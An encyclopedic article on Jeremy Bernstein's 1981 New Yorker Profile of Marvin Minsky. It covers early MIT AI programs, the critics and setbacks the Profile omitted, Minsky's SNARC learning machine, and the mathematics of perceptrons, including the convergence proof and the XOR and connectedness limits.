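# Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 New Yorker Profile of Marvin Minsky

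## What is the Profile, and was it The New Yorker's first major article on AI?

"A.I." is an article by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein about Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. The New Yorker published it on 14 December 1981. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that would require intelligence if a person did them, and Minsky had worked on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for more than twenty years. The article is one of the magazine's Profiles, a series of biographical portraits. At about 23,000 words, it is closer in length to a short book than to most magazine articles. Part of it is a biography of Minsky, part is a beginner's course in computing, and much of the rest consists of quotations from him.

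The Profile ran under the headline "A.I." in the printed issue of 14 December 1981. The New Yorker's website titles it "Marvin Minsky's Vision of the Future" and dates it 6 December 1981. The issue's date is 14 December, which was a Monday, because the magazine put Monday dates on its covers that year and 6 December was a Sunday. The website often dates old articles about a week before the cover date, so the discrepancy isn't evidence of a second version of the text.

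### The writer and his subject

Bernstein (1929–2025) earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1955 under the physicist Julian Schwinger, worked on elementary particles and cosmology, and taught for most of his career at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. He was also a staff writer at The New Yorker from 1961 to 1995. Many of his best-known profiles are of physicists, and he often knew his subjects.

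Bernstein also knew Minsky. They had met as Harvard undergraduates in the late 1940s, when Minsky was already interested in mathematics, psychology, biology and music. Bernstein went into a kind of physics that didn't require large computers, and he avoided them. By the end of the 1970s, computers were doing things he wanted to understand, so he sought out Minsky to explain them. The Profile is therefore friendly, because Bernstein approached Minsky more as a pupil than as an investigator. This helps with the explanations but is less helpful to readers who want to hear from Minsky's opponents.

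Minsky was 54 when the article came out. The son of a New York eye surgeon, he served in the US Navy at the end of the Second World War, graduated from Harvard in 1950 and took a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954, with a thesis on learning in networks of artificial nerve cells. He had built a machine that worked as such a network in 1951. As a Junior Fellow at Harvard in the mid-1950s, he invented the confocal microscope, which builds up a sharp image of a specimen point by point. In 1956 he helped run the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave AI its name. He joined the MIT faculty in 1958, and a year later he and the mathematician John McCarthy started the research group that became MIT's AI laboratory. He advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In 1969 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and with his colleague Seymour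 Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what one type of learning machine could and could not do. His 1974 paper on "frames", a scheme for storing everyday knowledge in a computer, was still influencing research when Bernstein visited him.

### Dartmouth and the two approaches to AI

McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proposed the Dartmouth workshop in 1955. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500. They started from the assumption that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Researchers came and went over the summer of 1956, and the workshop produced no joint result. But it brought together many of the people who would lead the field for the next two decades, and McCarthy's phrase "artificial intelligence" became the field's name.

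The proposal allowed for two quite different ideas of how to build a thinking machine, and much of the Profile makes little sense unless the reader knows both.

**Symbolic AI** represents knowledge as symbols, such as words, formulas or statements about a diagram, and has a program manipulate them by explicit rules. Most interesting problems have too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, so the programmer adds heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. This lets programmers write a program for a problem whose answer they don't know, as long as they know what sorts of thing are worth trying.

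Minsky worked through an example by hand at Dartmouth. Suppose a program has to prove that a triangle *ABC* with two equal sides, *AB* = *AC*, also has equal angles at *B* and *C*. One heuristic for proving that two angles are equal is to look for two congruent triangles (triangles of the same shape and size) in which those angles correspond. School textbooks usually supply the two triangles by drawing a line down the middle. Minsky's procedure had no rule for drawing extra lines, so it had to make do with the triangle it had, and compared *ABC* with its own mirror image, *ACB*:

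1. *AB* in the first triangle equals *AC* in the second, by assumption.
2. *AC* in the first equals *AB* in the second, for the same reason.
3. Both triangles share the angle at *A*.
4. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle at *B* equals the angle at *C*.

The proof is shorter than the textbook one. The ancient Greek mathematician Pappus had already found it, but Minsky had not put it into the procedure. Results like this understandably made people optimistic, because a few simple rules had produced something that looked like ingenuity without anyone having to explain how brains work.

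A **neural network** consists of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, counting some connections more heavily than others, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure shows the network examples and changes the strengths of the connections until the answers improve, without anyone writing rules for the task. The most famous early example was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a pattern recogniser that compares a weighted sum of evidence with a threshold.

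Minsky had begun with networks and moved to symbols, and by 1981 the symbolic approach dominated American AI. It dominates Bernstein's article as well.

### How Bernstein built the article

The Profile opens with a backgammon match in Monte Carlo in July 1979. Luigi Villa of Italy, who had just won the world championship, played BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie-Mellon University. The program ran on a computer in Pittsburgh and played through a robot at the tournament. It won 7–1 and took the $5,000 stake. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a board game.

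The match makes a good opening, but it was weaker evidence than the score suggests, because backgammon depends partly on dice and the match was short. Berliner later reviewed the moves and concluded that Villa had played better but the program had gotten luckier rolls. Programs reached the level of the best human players only in the early 1990s, with Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Bernstein wanted to know what it would mean for people's sense of their own worth if machines kept doing this sort of thing, and he turns to Minsky to explore that question.

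Bernstein then describes his visits to Minsky's house and the MIT laboratory, and tells the story of Minsky's childhood, education and early machines, largely in Minsky's own words. He pauses at times to explain to readers who have never seen a computer how transistors work as switches and why programmers need languages such as LISP, which McCarthy designed for manipulating lists of symbols and which long remained the standard language of AI research. Near the end he mostly quotes Minsky at length on what a mind is.

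Because Minsky supplies the biography, the history of the field and the theory of mind, readers can easily mistake his view of AI for that of AI researchers in general.

### In what sense was it the first?

The New Yorker had written about a machine that was supposed to think twenty-three years before the Profile. On 6 December 1958, it ran an item on Rosenblatt's perceptron in "The Talk of the Town", its section of short, light reports. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a book that combines poems about Rosenblatt with a history of the invention, list the item under the title "Rival", meaning a rival to the human brain, on pages 44 and 45. They credit it to Harding Mason, D. Stewart and Brendan Gill.

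Dobson and Mosteirin repeat several of its lines. Rosenblatt picks up a cream pitcher and remarks, "I recognize this as a pitcher, though I've never seen it before", which illustrates generalisation, the ability to put a new object into a familiar class. To a question about practical uses he replies that "use follows invention". Asked what the perceptron could not do, he throws up his hands and offers love, hope and despair. The physical perceptron had not yet been built, and Rosenblatt had only a simulation running on an ordinary digital computer. He later complained that the press had covered his work like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Dobson and Mosteirin say he was himself given to speculative predictions, and they leave open who oversold his work.

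Even "Rival" was not quite The New Yorker's first coverage of AI. It opens by reminding readers of an earlier report, by the same writers, on an IBM computer that could play a fair game of chess.

Bernstein himself had already written about computers at length for the magazine, which matters because the claim is about major articles and the pieces above could be dismissed as squibs. "The Analytical Engine" (Bernstein, 1963), named after the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, had at least two instalments in *Profiles*. The Computer History Museum has a proof of the second, dated October 1963, among the papers of J. Presper Eckert, who co-designed the early electronic computer ENIAC. The proof is headed "Profiles", so the 1981 article was not the magazine's first Profile about computing.

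The articles became part of a book the following year. *The analytical engine* (Bernstein, 1964) covers the history of electronic computers, the people who developed them, their uses in science and industry, and their relation to the human brain in 113 pages. Kirkus Reviews (1964) called it "an engaging essay in five parts" and praised its explanation of how to program a problem in FORTRAN, an early language for scientific calculation. The reviewer also mentioned Alan Turing's work on problems that no computer can solve, and a comparison of computers with mental processes. The book was mainly about computers, and whether machines resemble minds was one of several topics. That discussion may also have appeared in the magazine, which had run only parts of the book.

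Bernstein writes in the Profile as an inexperienced visitor to the laboratory, but this is partly a literary device. He may have avoided large machines in his own research, yet these earlier articles show that he had been explaining computing to the public for eighteen years when the Profile appeared.

Bernstein came close to the subject again in 1966, with a Profile of Kubrick during the making of *2001*, a film in which an intelligent computer turns on its crew. The magazine had also mentioned Minsky in passing earlier in 1981, in a "Talk of the Town" item about the Rubik's Cube. Martins (1981), a 2 April message titled *New Yorker* and sent to a mailing list for cube enthusiasts, reported that the item was on page 29 of the 30 March issue and added, "Also mentions Marvin Minsky!"

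The 1981 Profile seems to have been the magazine's first full-length article mainly about AI research and its first Profile of an AI researcher, since no earlier New Yorker piece that fits either description is known. Earlier pieces had already reported on a learning machine, compared computers with brains, and mentioned Minsky. The magazine's early enthusiasm had been for a neural network, but Minsky, the subject of its first long article on AI, had co-written the best-known critique of such networks.

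### Reprint and later use

Bernstein expanded the Profile for *Science Observed*, a collection of his essays that Basic Books published in 1982 and that the physicist Philip Anderson reviewed. A passage in the book may therefore not have appeared in the magazine.

Almost thirty years after the Profile, Bernstein (2011) said in *Marvin Minsky*, a 54-second clip from the interview archive Web of Stories, that he had enjoyed writing it very much. He called Minsky "one of nature's originals" and remembered a house full of gadgets, and a machine at the laboratory that Minsky told him to be careful of, "because it comes after people". He also said he believed that Minsky had invented the word "hacker". This is very probably wrong, because members of MIT's model railway club were already using "hack" for a clever or playful piece of technical work in the 1950s, around the time Minsky arrived.

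The most widely repeated passage from the Profile comes early in the article, where Minsky recalls that as a student he saw only three scientific problems that interested him. Genetics was interesting but perhaps not profound, physics was profound but solvable, and intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound". He couldn't remember considering anything else worth doing. When Minsky died in January 2016, The New York Times repeated the remark in its obituary and credited The New Yorker. Friedel (2016), in *AI pioneer Marvin Minsky dies at 88*, used it on the chess site ChessBase to summarize Minsky's whole outlook, but left out the comparison to genetics and physics that preceded it.

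## How did it present the MIT laboratory, and what did it leave out?

Bernstein found about a hundred people working on three floors of a modern building in Technology Square, across the street from the main MIT campus. Seven were professors, most of them Minsky's former students, and about twenty-five were graduate students. Others were programmers whom Minsky affectionately called hackers, a name that had nothing to do with breaking into computers. The hackers were mostly people who had come to MIT as students and become so absorbed in computers that some never finished their degrees. They had connected the laboratory's large computer so that it could open the doors and summon the elevators. A trophy from a chess tournament stood on top of the computer.

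*A Marriage of Convenience*, a history of the laboratory by four MIT students (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), describes the first hackers as the members of the model railway club who cared more about the switching system than about the trains. The hackers hated the big IBM machines of the 1950s because only the operators could touch them. A user handed over a deck of punched cards and came back a day or two later, usually to find that the program had failed. Minsky told Bernstein that even a small program could take ten attempts. Time-sharing, which McCarthy championed at MIT, switched the computer rapidly between many users, so each could correct mistakes at a terminal as they came up.

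Bernstein explains this well, but he doesn't mention that the hackers later wrote their own system, the Incompatible Timesharing System, whose name mocked MIT's official Compatible Time-Sharing System. Chiou and colleagues treat this difference in culture as one reason the AI group eventually left the larger computing project it belonged to.

### Money and founding dates

The early money came easily. In Bernstein's version, Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, met Minsky and McCarthy in a hallway, liked what they told him about their work and asked whether they needed funds. Wiesner had a joint grant from the armed services to spend, and for some years Minsky and McCarthy wrote no research proposals. Joel Moses, a former student of Minsky's, told Chiou and colleagues nearly the same story, but in his version Minsky and McCarthy asked for the money, and the sum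 was $50,000.

Much larger sums followed around 1963, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began giving about $3 million a year to Project MAC, which brought MIT's computer researchers together. About $1 million of this went to the AI group. By 1981 the laboratory was receiving some $2.5 million a year from various government agencies, all of which wanted written proposals. US consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1963, so the 1981 budget was worth slightly less than ARPA's original $1 million. Hardware had become far cheaper, but this helped only so much because the laboratory was already spending nearly all its money on people by the early 1970s.

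Bernstein gives two founding dates, 1958 for the group and 1968 for the formal laboratory. The 1958 date is reasonable. Wiesner (1971), by then MIT's provost, also wrote that the group had been active since 1958. Chiou and colleagues and the Computer History Museum give 1959, although Moses put the hallway conversation at "about 1958". Two professors and a couple of students could easily have started work some months before they had a budget.

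The second date is wrong. Wiesner's letter announcing the laboratory's "formal establishment" is dated 25 January 1971, and Chiou and colleagues place the group's decision to leave Project MAC in 1970. The letter also names Minsky and Papert as co-directors, while Bernstein mentions only Minsky as director.

### Calculus and picture puzzles

The programs Bernstein describes in most detail were doctoral projects from the 1960s and early 1970s. All were symbolic AI programs, and the newest was about ten years old when the article came out.

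James Slagle's SAINT (1961) did symbolic integration, the part of freshman calculus that involves finding a formula whose rate of change is a given formula. There is no single recipe for this, so students learn a table of standard answers and some tricks for turning a new problem into one the table covers. Slagle gave the program similar tools, with 26 standard forms and 18 procedures for transforming a problem. SAINT first checked whether the problem matched a standard form. If not, it tried transformations that might produce something easier, broke hard problems into parts and continued until it had solved every part or had nothing left to try.

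The integral of *x*·e^(*x*²), for example, isn't in a basic table. But if *u* = *x*², then *x* d*x* is half of d*u*, and the problem becomes half the integral of e^*u*, which any table contains. The answer is ½e^(*x*²) plus a constant. The hard part for a program is finding a helpful substitution among many useless ones, and the heuristics help it do that.

SAINT solved 84 of 86 test problems. Bernstein writes that the other two were beyond it, which is true but makes the failure sound deeper than it was. Both needed partial fractions, a standard method of splitting a complicated fraction into simpler ones, which Slagle had left out because the computer lacked the memory for it. *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* reports that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems taken from MIT, in an average of two minutes each. Both failures were therefore among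 the MIT problems, and SAINT solved all of the other 32.

Bernstein presents MACSYMA, an algebra system that physicists were using by 1981, as a development of this work. It was, but Moses, who helped build MACSYMA, had deliberately moved away from Slagle's approach. His 1960s integration program relied less on searching and more on recognising at once which method a problem needed.

Thomas Evans's program (1963) tackled a type of question common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five others? In Bernstein's example, A has a large shape above a small one, and in B the large shape has moved down to surround the small one. The program worked out this change by comparing descriptions of A and B that used terms such as "inside", "above" and "left". It then matched the parts of A with those of C and looked for the answer in which C had undergone the same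 change.

The program needed a procedure even to decide whether a point was inside a closed curve. It drew a line from the point in one direction and counted how often the line crossed the curve. An odd number of crossings means the point is inside, and an even number means it is outside.

Evans's program did about as well on analogy problems as an intelligent high-school student, but it did not work from pictures. Evans typed in descriptions of the figures in a small language he had invented, because the vision programs of the time were too unreliable. Minsky thought the program's method was "pretty lifelike", but the evidence for this was thin. He banned psychological data from the laboratory, and he and Evans had designed the method by asking themselves how they solved such puzzles. The program showed that an explicit procedure can solve analogy problems, but not that people use the same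 one.

### Programs that took instructions in English

Minsky was more impressed by programs that did childish things than by programs that did calculus. He told Bernstein that children combine many kinds of knowledge, whereas calculus takes a kind of expertise he considered fundamentally easy. One of his favourites was a question-answering program by a student, Bertram Raphael. Given the facts that John is a boy and that a hand has five fingers, it could answer that John has ten fingers.

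Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT (1964) solved algebra problems written in ordinary sentences. It treated every sentence as an equation. The word "is" usually meant that the phrases on either side were equal, and "per" meant division. In one problem, a car's gas consumption is 15 miles per gallon, the distance between Boston and New York is 250 miles, and the question is how many gallons a trip between them uses. Minsky explained the solution to Bernstein roughly as follows:

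1. The sentence about the cities says that some distance is 250 miles. Call the distance *x*, so that *x* = 250.
2. "Miles per gallon" means a number of miles divided by a number of gallons, and the result here is 15.
3. The question asks for a number of gallons. Call it *y*, so that *x*/*y* = 15.
4. Put 250 in place of *x*. Then 250/*y* = 15, and *y* = 250/15, or about 16.7 gallons.

The arithmetic is right, but Minsky simplified what the program did. *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) prints its output for this problem. STUDENT set the distance equal to 250 miles and the car's gas consumption equal to 15 miles per gallon, then reported that it didn't have enough equations, because nothing in the problem connected the distance to the gallons used. It then searched a store of general facts that Bobrow had supplied, which included the fact that distance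 equals gas consumption times the number of gallons used. The program assumed that "distance" here meant the distance between Boston and New York and made similar assumptions about the other two phrases, which gave it the equation it needed.

Minsky did add that the program "knows" that miles per gallon times gallons gives the total distance. A person had typed that fact in, though a reader of the Profile would naturally suppose that the program had worked it out from the word "per". The only other stored fact about travel, that distance equals speed times time, was no help with this problem. The procedure would have worked just as well with nonsense words in place of "gas" and "gallons" in both the problem and the stored fact.

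Another of Bobrow's examples shows the same thing. The problem is to find the weight of a ship's cargo when the ship's gross weight is 20,000 tons and its net weight is 15,000 tons. STUDENT couldn't solve it, so it asked the user for more relationships among the quantities in the problem, and listed "tons" as one of those quantities. When the user typed that the cargo's weight is the difference between the gross and net weights, it answered 5,000 tons. Bobrow used "understanding" to mean only that a program could accept sentences and answer questions based on them, and he thought a program able to understand a large part of English was still far off.

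Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he finished at the start of the 1970s as a student of Papert's, was more ambitious. It accepted typed commands about a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids, which existed only as a simulation with a picture on a screen. A typical command was to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. To carry this out, the program had to:

- work out the grammar of the sentence,
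- use the current scene to decide which block "the one you are holding" referred to,
- search for a taller block,
- turn the command into a series of smaller goals, such as putting down the first block and making room in the box.

SHRDLU also kept a record of these goals, so it could later answer questions about why it had moved something. Winograd wrote the planning part in a language based on PLANNER, in which a programmer lists suggestions for reaching goals without specifying in advance when the program will use them. He could also teach the program new words. He defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one, finding for itself that the pyramid had to go on top.

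Bernstein gets one detail wrong that shows how closely SHRDLU depended on wording. He writes that if someone asked it to pick up "a pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one. In Winograd's published dialogue, the command was to grasp *the* pyramid. "A pyramid" would have let the program choose, as in another command Bernstein quotes.

SHRDLU is the most impressive program in the article, but its world was tiny and contained only what Winograd had put there. Years later Winograd said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program robust enough for other people to use. That explains why the sample conversation is so good and why so little of it carried over to ordinary language.

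### The arm and the camera

The laboratory had more trouble with real blocks. In 1962 Henry Ernst, a student of Minsky's and Shannon's, attached a computer-controlled arm to a wall and programmed it to collect blocks from a table and put them in a box. The arm had light sensors in its fingertips and no camera. The program treated any object less than three inches long as a block and anything longer as the box. If someone moved the box, the arm searched for it.

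Later in the decade Minsky, Papert and the hackers connected a television camera to a computer and a new arm. The camera system tended to pick out shadows instead of objects. After they fixed this, the arm reached for reflections, which were often the brightest things in view. A graduate student, David Waltz, largely solved the problem for scenes made of blocks, with a method that listed what each line in an image might be, such as an edge or the border of a shadow, and then eliminated the interpretations that conflicted where lines met. By 1970 the system could look at a simple bridge of blocks and build a copy. The arm could also catch a ball, and it sometimes tried to catch people, so the researchers put a fence around it.

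### Did Bernstein hide the failures?

Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Bell Laboratories and Princeton, reviewed *Science Observed*, the book containing the expanded Profile, in Physics Today in September 1982. He enjoyed Bernstein's writing but thought that his "wart-free portraits" showed scientists as they would wish to appear. He wrote that the piece on Minsky left readers with "far too positive a view" of AI. He said it left out notable failures: speech recognition, pattern recognition, linguistics, the game of Go and the "economic mess of software glut".

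About half of this criticism is unfair to the magazine text. Bernstein says that machine translation was "not a notable success", and explains that word-by-word translation produces absurdities because words are ambiguous. He quotes Minsky admitting that no machine could yet recognise arbitrary words in ordinary speech, and spends several paragraphs on the troubles with vision. He cites Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on SHRDLU's inability to handle "hazy" language, such as a question about how many blocks "go on top of each other" to make a steeple. Minsky also says that PLANNER programs were so hard to predict that nobody tried to use the language anymore. Anderson was reading a longer version, but it seems unlikely that Bernstein removed all these passages while expanding the article.

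Anderson was right about Go. Bernstein writes that machine champions in checkers, chess and Go would follow the one in backgammon, "probably quite soon", but doesn't mention how badly computers then played Go. A program first beat one of the world's top players in 2016. Bernstein also says little about the cost of producing software.

His broader complaint holds up better than his list, because Bernstein presents most of the failures as obstacles in a story of progress. For example, the camera confuses shadows with objects, and then Waltz comes up with a theory. Machine translation fails before Minsky's students start to work seriously on meaning. Bernstein includes a few outside doubts, from Hofstadter and from the biologist Francis Crick, who warned that the concentration on computer programs might be misleading. But nobody in the article argues that the laboratory's whole approach might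 be mistaken, though Bernstein could easily have found people who did.

### The critics and setbacks he left out

**Hubert Dreyfus** taught philosophy at MIT until 1968. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that intelligence depends on bodily skill and a feel for situations, which nobody can turn completely into facts and rules. Papert had already answered an earlier version of the argument in a 1968 memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs and mistaking the weaknesses of early ones for permanent limits. In 1967 Dreyfus, who had been scornful about computer chess, lost a game to a program by Richard Greenblatt, one of the hackers Bernstein names. The same program probably won the trophy that Bernstein saw.

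Papert had a point about chess, but the difficulties with shadows and with phrases like "go on top of each other" are roughly what Dreyfus would have predicted. Readers of the Profile would benefit from knowing that someone had predicted them.

Bernstein doesn't mention the philosopher John Searle or the "Chinese room" argument that Searle, who taught at Berkeley, published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and producing convincing answers without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, and explicitly applied this conclusion to SHRDLU. Minsky replied in the same journal issue that a science of mind shouldn't start from everyday ideas such as "belief", and should look for new concepts that explain why some machines and animals can do things that others can't.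 Bernstein mentions that many people would call even a humanlike machine a mere simulation of intelligence, but he moves straight on to Minsky's more hopeful opinion.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer science professor, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions require human judgment and compassion, so people should not leave them to computers even if computers could make them. McCarthy, by then at Stanford, called the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that such vehement and vague moral condemnation invites abuse by the authorities. The book also describes MIT's hackers as unkempt compulsives who neglected food and sleep, whereas the Profile portrays them as a charming group.

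Bernstein also omits the Lighthill report of 1973, in which the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill argued that methods which worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities exploded. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about this explosion from the start, and that Lighthill had ignored AI's central aim of studying intelligent problem-solving for its own sake. Britain nevertheless severely cut support for AI research.

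This omission is easier to defend in an article about an American laboratory, but funding had tightened in the United States too. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. In the mid-1970s ARPA declined to renew the speech-recognition programme that had paid for HEARSAY, a system Bernstein mentions as a success. Of all this, the Profile mentions only that "things changed", that the laboratory had to start writing proposals, and that Minsky gave up the directorship because he was tired of them.

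Bernstein also left out some good news for AI. **Expert systems**, programs that apply hundreds of rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task, were just becoming a business. The Digital Equipment Corporation, which Bernstein praises for taking up time-sharing, had been using one since 1980 to work out which components each customer's computer needed. Minsky's preference for childlike common sense over narrow expertise may explain the omission.

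The commercial boom had also reached the laboratory. Greenblatt and Russell Noftsker, both hackers in the article, had founded rival companies to sell computers designed for LISP, and Noftsker's had hired away many of the laboratory's best programmers. Bernstein describes the hackers as a community just as it was breaking up.

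## What did it say about learning machines, and was it right?

Unlike the laboratory's programs, Minsky's first learning machine did not follow rules that someone had written for it. In the summer of 1951, he and Dean Edmonds, a fellow Princeton student who knew a great deal about electronics, went to Harvard and built a network of forty artificial neurons that learned from rewards. People now call it SNARC. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, a 2011 clip from the Web of Stories archive, Minsky said the name stood for "Stochastic Neural Analogue Reinforcement Computer or something".

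### The machine that learned a maze

The machine was about the size of a grand piano, and its builders wired the units together largely at random. Minsky, in *Show and tell*, another of the 2011 clips, explained how a unit learned:

1. A knob set the probability, from zero to one, that a signal entering the unit would come out again.
2. If a signal got through, a capacitor held a charge for a few seconds, which recorded that the unit had just fired.
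3. When the machine did something the operator liked, the operator pressed a button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran to all forty knobs.
4. A clutch connected the chain only to units that still held a charge. Their knobs turned a little, and turned further if the unit had fired more recently.

Units that had contributed to a success became more likely to pass a signal next time. The Profile describes the learner as a "rat", a signal that wandered through the network towards a chosen end point while lights showed its position. Because of a mistake in the circuits, the builders could run several rats at once, and when one found a good path, the others tended to follow it. Something in the machine was usually broken, but because the wiring was random, a dead unit made little difference.

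Bernstein says the machine had 300 vacuum tubes. Some later accounts say 3,000, and *The Rat Brain Built from Bomber Parts*, a web page, attributes that figure to Minsky without citing a source. Bernstein's number is almost certainly right. Minsky told him that each neuron needed six tubes, so forty neurons would have used 240 and left some for the other circuits. A machine with 3,000 tubes would have had about a sixth as many as ENIAC, and Minsky and Edmonds had only a couple of thousand dollars.

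It's less clear who provided the money. In the Profile it was the Office of Naval Research, but in *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, from 2011, Minsky named the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Both versions rest on his memory. In the later one he also had to work out which summer it had been, so the account he gave thirty years earlier is probably more reliable.

Writers on the machine still depend heavily on Bernstein, although Minsky described the hardware in a Harvard report of January 1952. Akst quotes the Profile in *Machine, Learning, 1951* (The Scientist), but he treats the lights as only "one theory" of how the builders followed the rats, while Bernstein describes them as fact. MIT Technology Review's *Marvin Minsky Reflects on a Life in AI* calls SNARC the first learning machine, which goes too far, because Minsky copied his maze from one that Claude Shannon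 had already built for a machine that learned with relays. Bernstein more carefully calls SNARC "one of the first electronic learning machines, and perhaps the very first".

### Why Minsky gave up on networks

SNARC learned some things and failed to learn others, and Minsky decided almost as soon as it was finished that the theory behind it wasn't good enough. The machine acted at random until it got a reward, so it could never plan. In his doctoral thesis, he proposed a second memory to record what had followed each response. A network could then predict the result of an action before trying it.

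Minsky hoped for a while that a big enough network with enough memory loops might "get lucky" and start to imagine things. He eventually decided that either the idea was wrong or it would need "thousands or millions of neurons", far more than he could afford. Bernstein asked why he hadn't simulated the network on a computer. Minsky replied that the machines of the time were frighteningly complicated and too small, since even John von Neumann's computer at Princeton had only about a thousand words of memory.

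Nathaniel Rochester of IBM did try a simulation with several hundred neurons. He arrived at the Dartmouth workshop with a cubic foot of printouts in which he could see nothing happening. Minsky took this as support for his decision, though he admitted that someone who didn't know what to look for might have missed something.

The estimate of size was good. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 win in an image-recognition contest did much to start the current AI boom, had about 650,000 units. But a million of Minsky's 1951 units would probably not have worked either. A single reward button sent the same signal to every unit that had recently fired, whether or not it had helped, and each unit learns less from such a signal as the network grows.

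### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt had been at the Bronx High School of Science with Minsky. Bernstein had talked to Rosenblatt in the early 1960s about how the perceptron worked, and he describes the hardware clearly. A grid of 400 photocells received an image. Each of 512 "associator" units had up to forty connections to randomly chosen photocells and sent a signal if its input was above a threshold. The signals went to response units, which gave the machine's answer. Rosenblatt wired the associators at random because many researchers then thought the brain was wired that way.

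Bernstein is vaguer about the learning. He writes that the operator showed the machine an "A", moved or deformed it, and suppressed the wrong responses. The rule behind this is simple. Call the signals reaching a response unit *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and give each a weight, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The unit responds if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … > *θ*,

where *θ* is its threshold. After a correct answer, nothing changes. If the unit fails to respond when it should, add each signal to its weight and lower the threshold by one. If it responds when it shouldn't, subtract each signal from its weight and raise the threshold by one.

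Suppose a unit has to learn to respond when at least one of two inputs is on. It starts with both weights and the threshold at zero, and repeatedly receives the four input combinations in this order: neither, first only, second only, both. After four mistakes, both weights are 1, the threshold is 0, and the unit makes no more mistakes.

Rosenblatt conjectured that this procedure always works, and he was right provided that some choice of weights and threshold classifies every training example correctly. The procedure will then find such a choice after a finite number of corrections, a result known as the **perceptron convergence theorem**. Bernstein's summary leaves out the condition and says only that the machine learns to recognise patterns. Soon afterwards, though, he quotes Minsky, who includes the condition by saying that the machine had to be physically capable of the task.

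Minsky also told Bernstein that the theorem was "very hard to prove". That may have been true at first, but the standard proof is now short:

- Treat the threshold as one more weight, on an input fixed at −1. Reverse the signs of the examples that should get no response, so that a correct answer always means a positive sum *w*·*x*.
- Suppose an ideal set of weights *u*, of length 1, gives every example a sum of at least *γ*, where *γ* is positive, and no example is longer than *R*.
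- Start *w* at zero. Each correction adds a misclassified example to *w*, which raises *w*·*u* by at least *γ*. It raises the squared length of *w* by at most *R*², because *w*·*x* wasn't positive.
- After *k* corrections, *w*·*u* is at least *kγ*, while the length of *w* is at most *R*√*k*. Since *w*·*u* can't be greater than the length of *w*, *k* is at most (*R*/*γ*)².

Minsky admired Rosenblatt for guessing this and began to look for tasks that did not meet the condition. He noted that a perceptron could tell an E from an F, or a 5 from a 6, but failed when the background had slanted lines. He thought its supporters had misled themselves by testing it on very clean examples.

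### What a perceptron can't do

The simplest failure needs only two inputs. Suppose a unit has to respond when exactly one of them is on. The four cases require:

- neither on: 0 ≤ *θ*
- first only: *w*₁ > *θ*
- second only: *w*₂ > *θ*
- both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The first inequality implies that 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so no amount of training can find them.

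This limit applies to a single unit connected directly to the inputs, but Rosenblatt's machine had associators in between. An associator that detects when both inputs are on solves the problem if its signal gets a weight of −2. With one associator for every possible picture, a perceptron could classify anything, but it would need an absurd number. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture each associator has to be connected to.

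Small detectors are enough for some tasks, but for others, such as deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, no number of them is enough. For example, a picture might show three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one link goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is left unattached.

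Now suppose that no detector is wide enough to see both ends. Let *L*↑ and *L*↓ be the weighted total from the detectors that see the left end, with its link up or down. Let *R*↑ and *R*↓ be the same for the right end, and let *M* be the total from the rest. To respond only to connected figures, the perceptron needs:

- *L*↑ + *R*↓ + *M* > *θ*
- *L*↓ + *R*↑ + *M* > *θ*
- *L*↑ + *R*↑ + *M* ≤ *θ*
- *L*↓ + *R*↓ + *M* ≤ *θ*

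The first two lines add up to more than 2*θ* and the last two to no more than 2*θ*, yet the two sums contain exactly the same terms. Minsky and Papert used four figures of this kind. They also proved a harder result, that detectors with a fixed limit on how many points each can examine cannot tell whether a figure is connected, even if those points can be anywhere in the picture.

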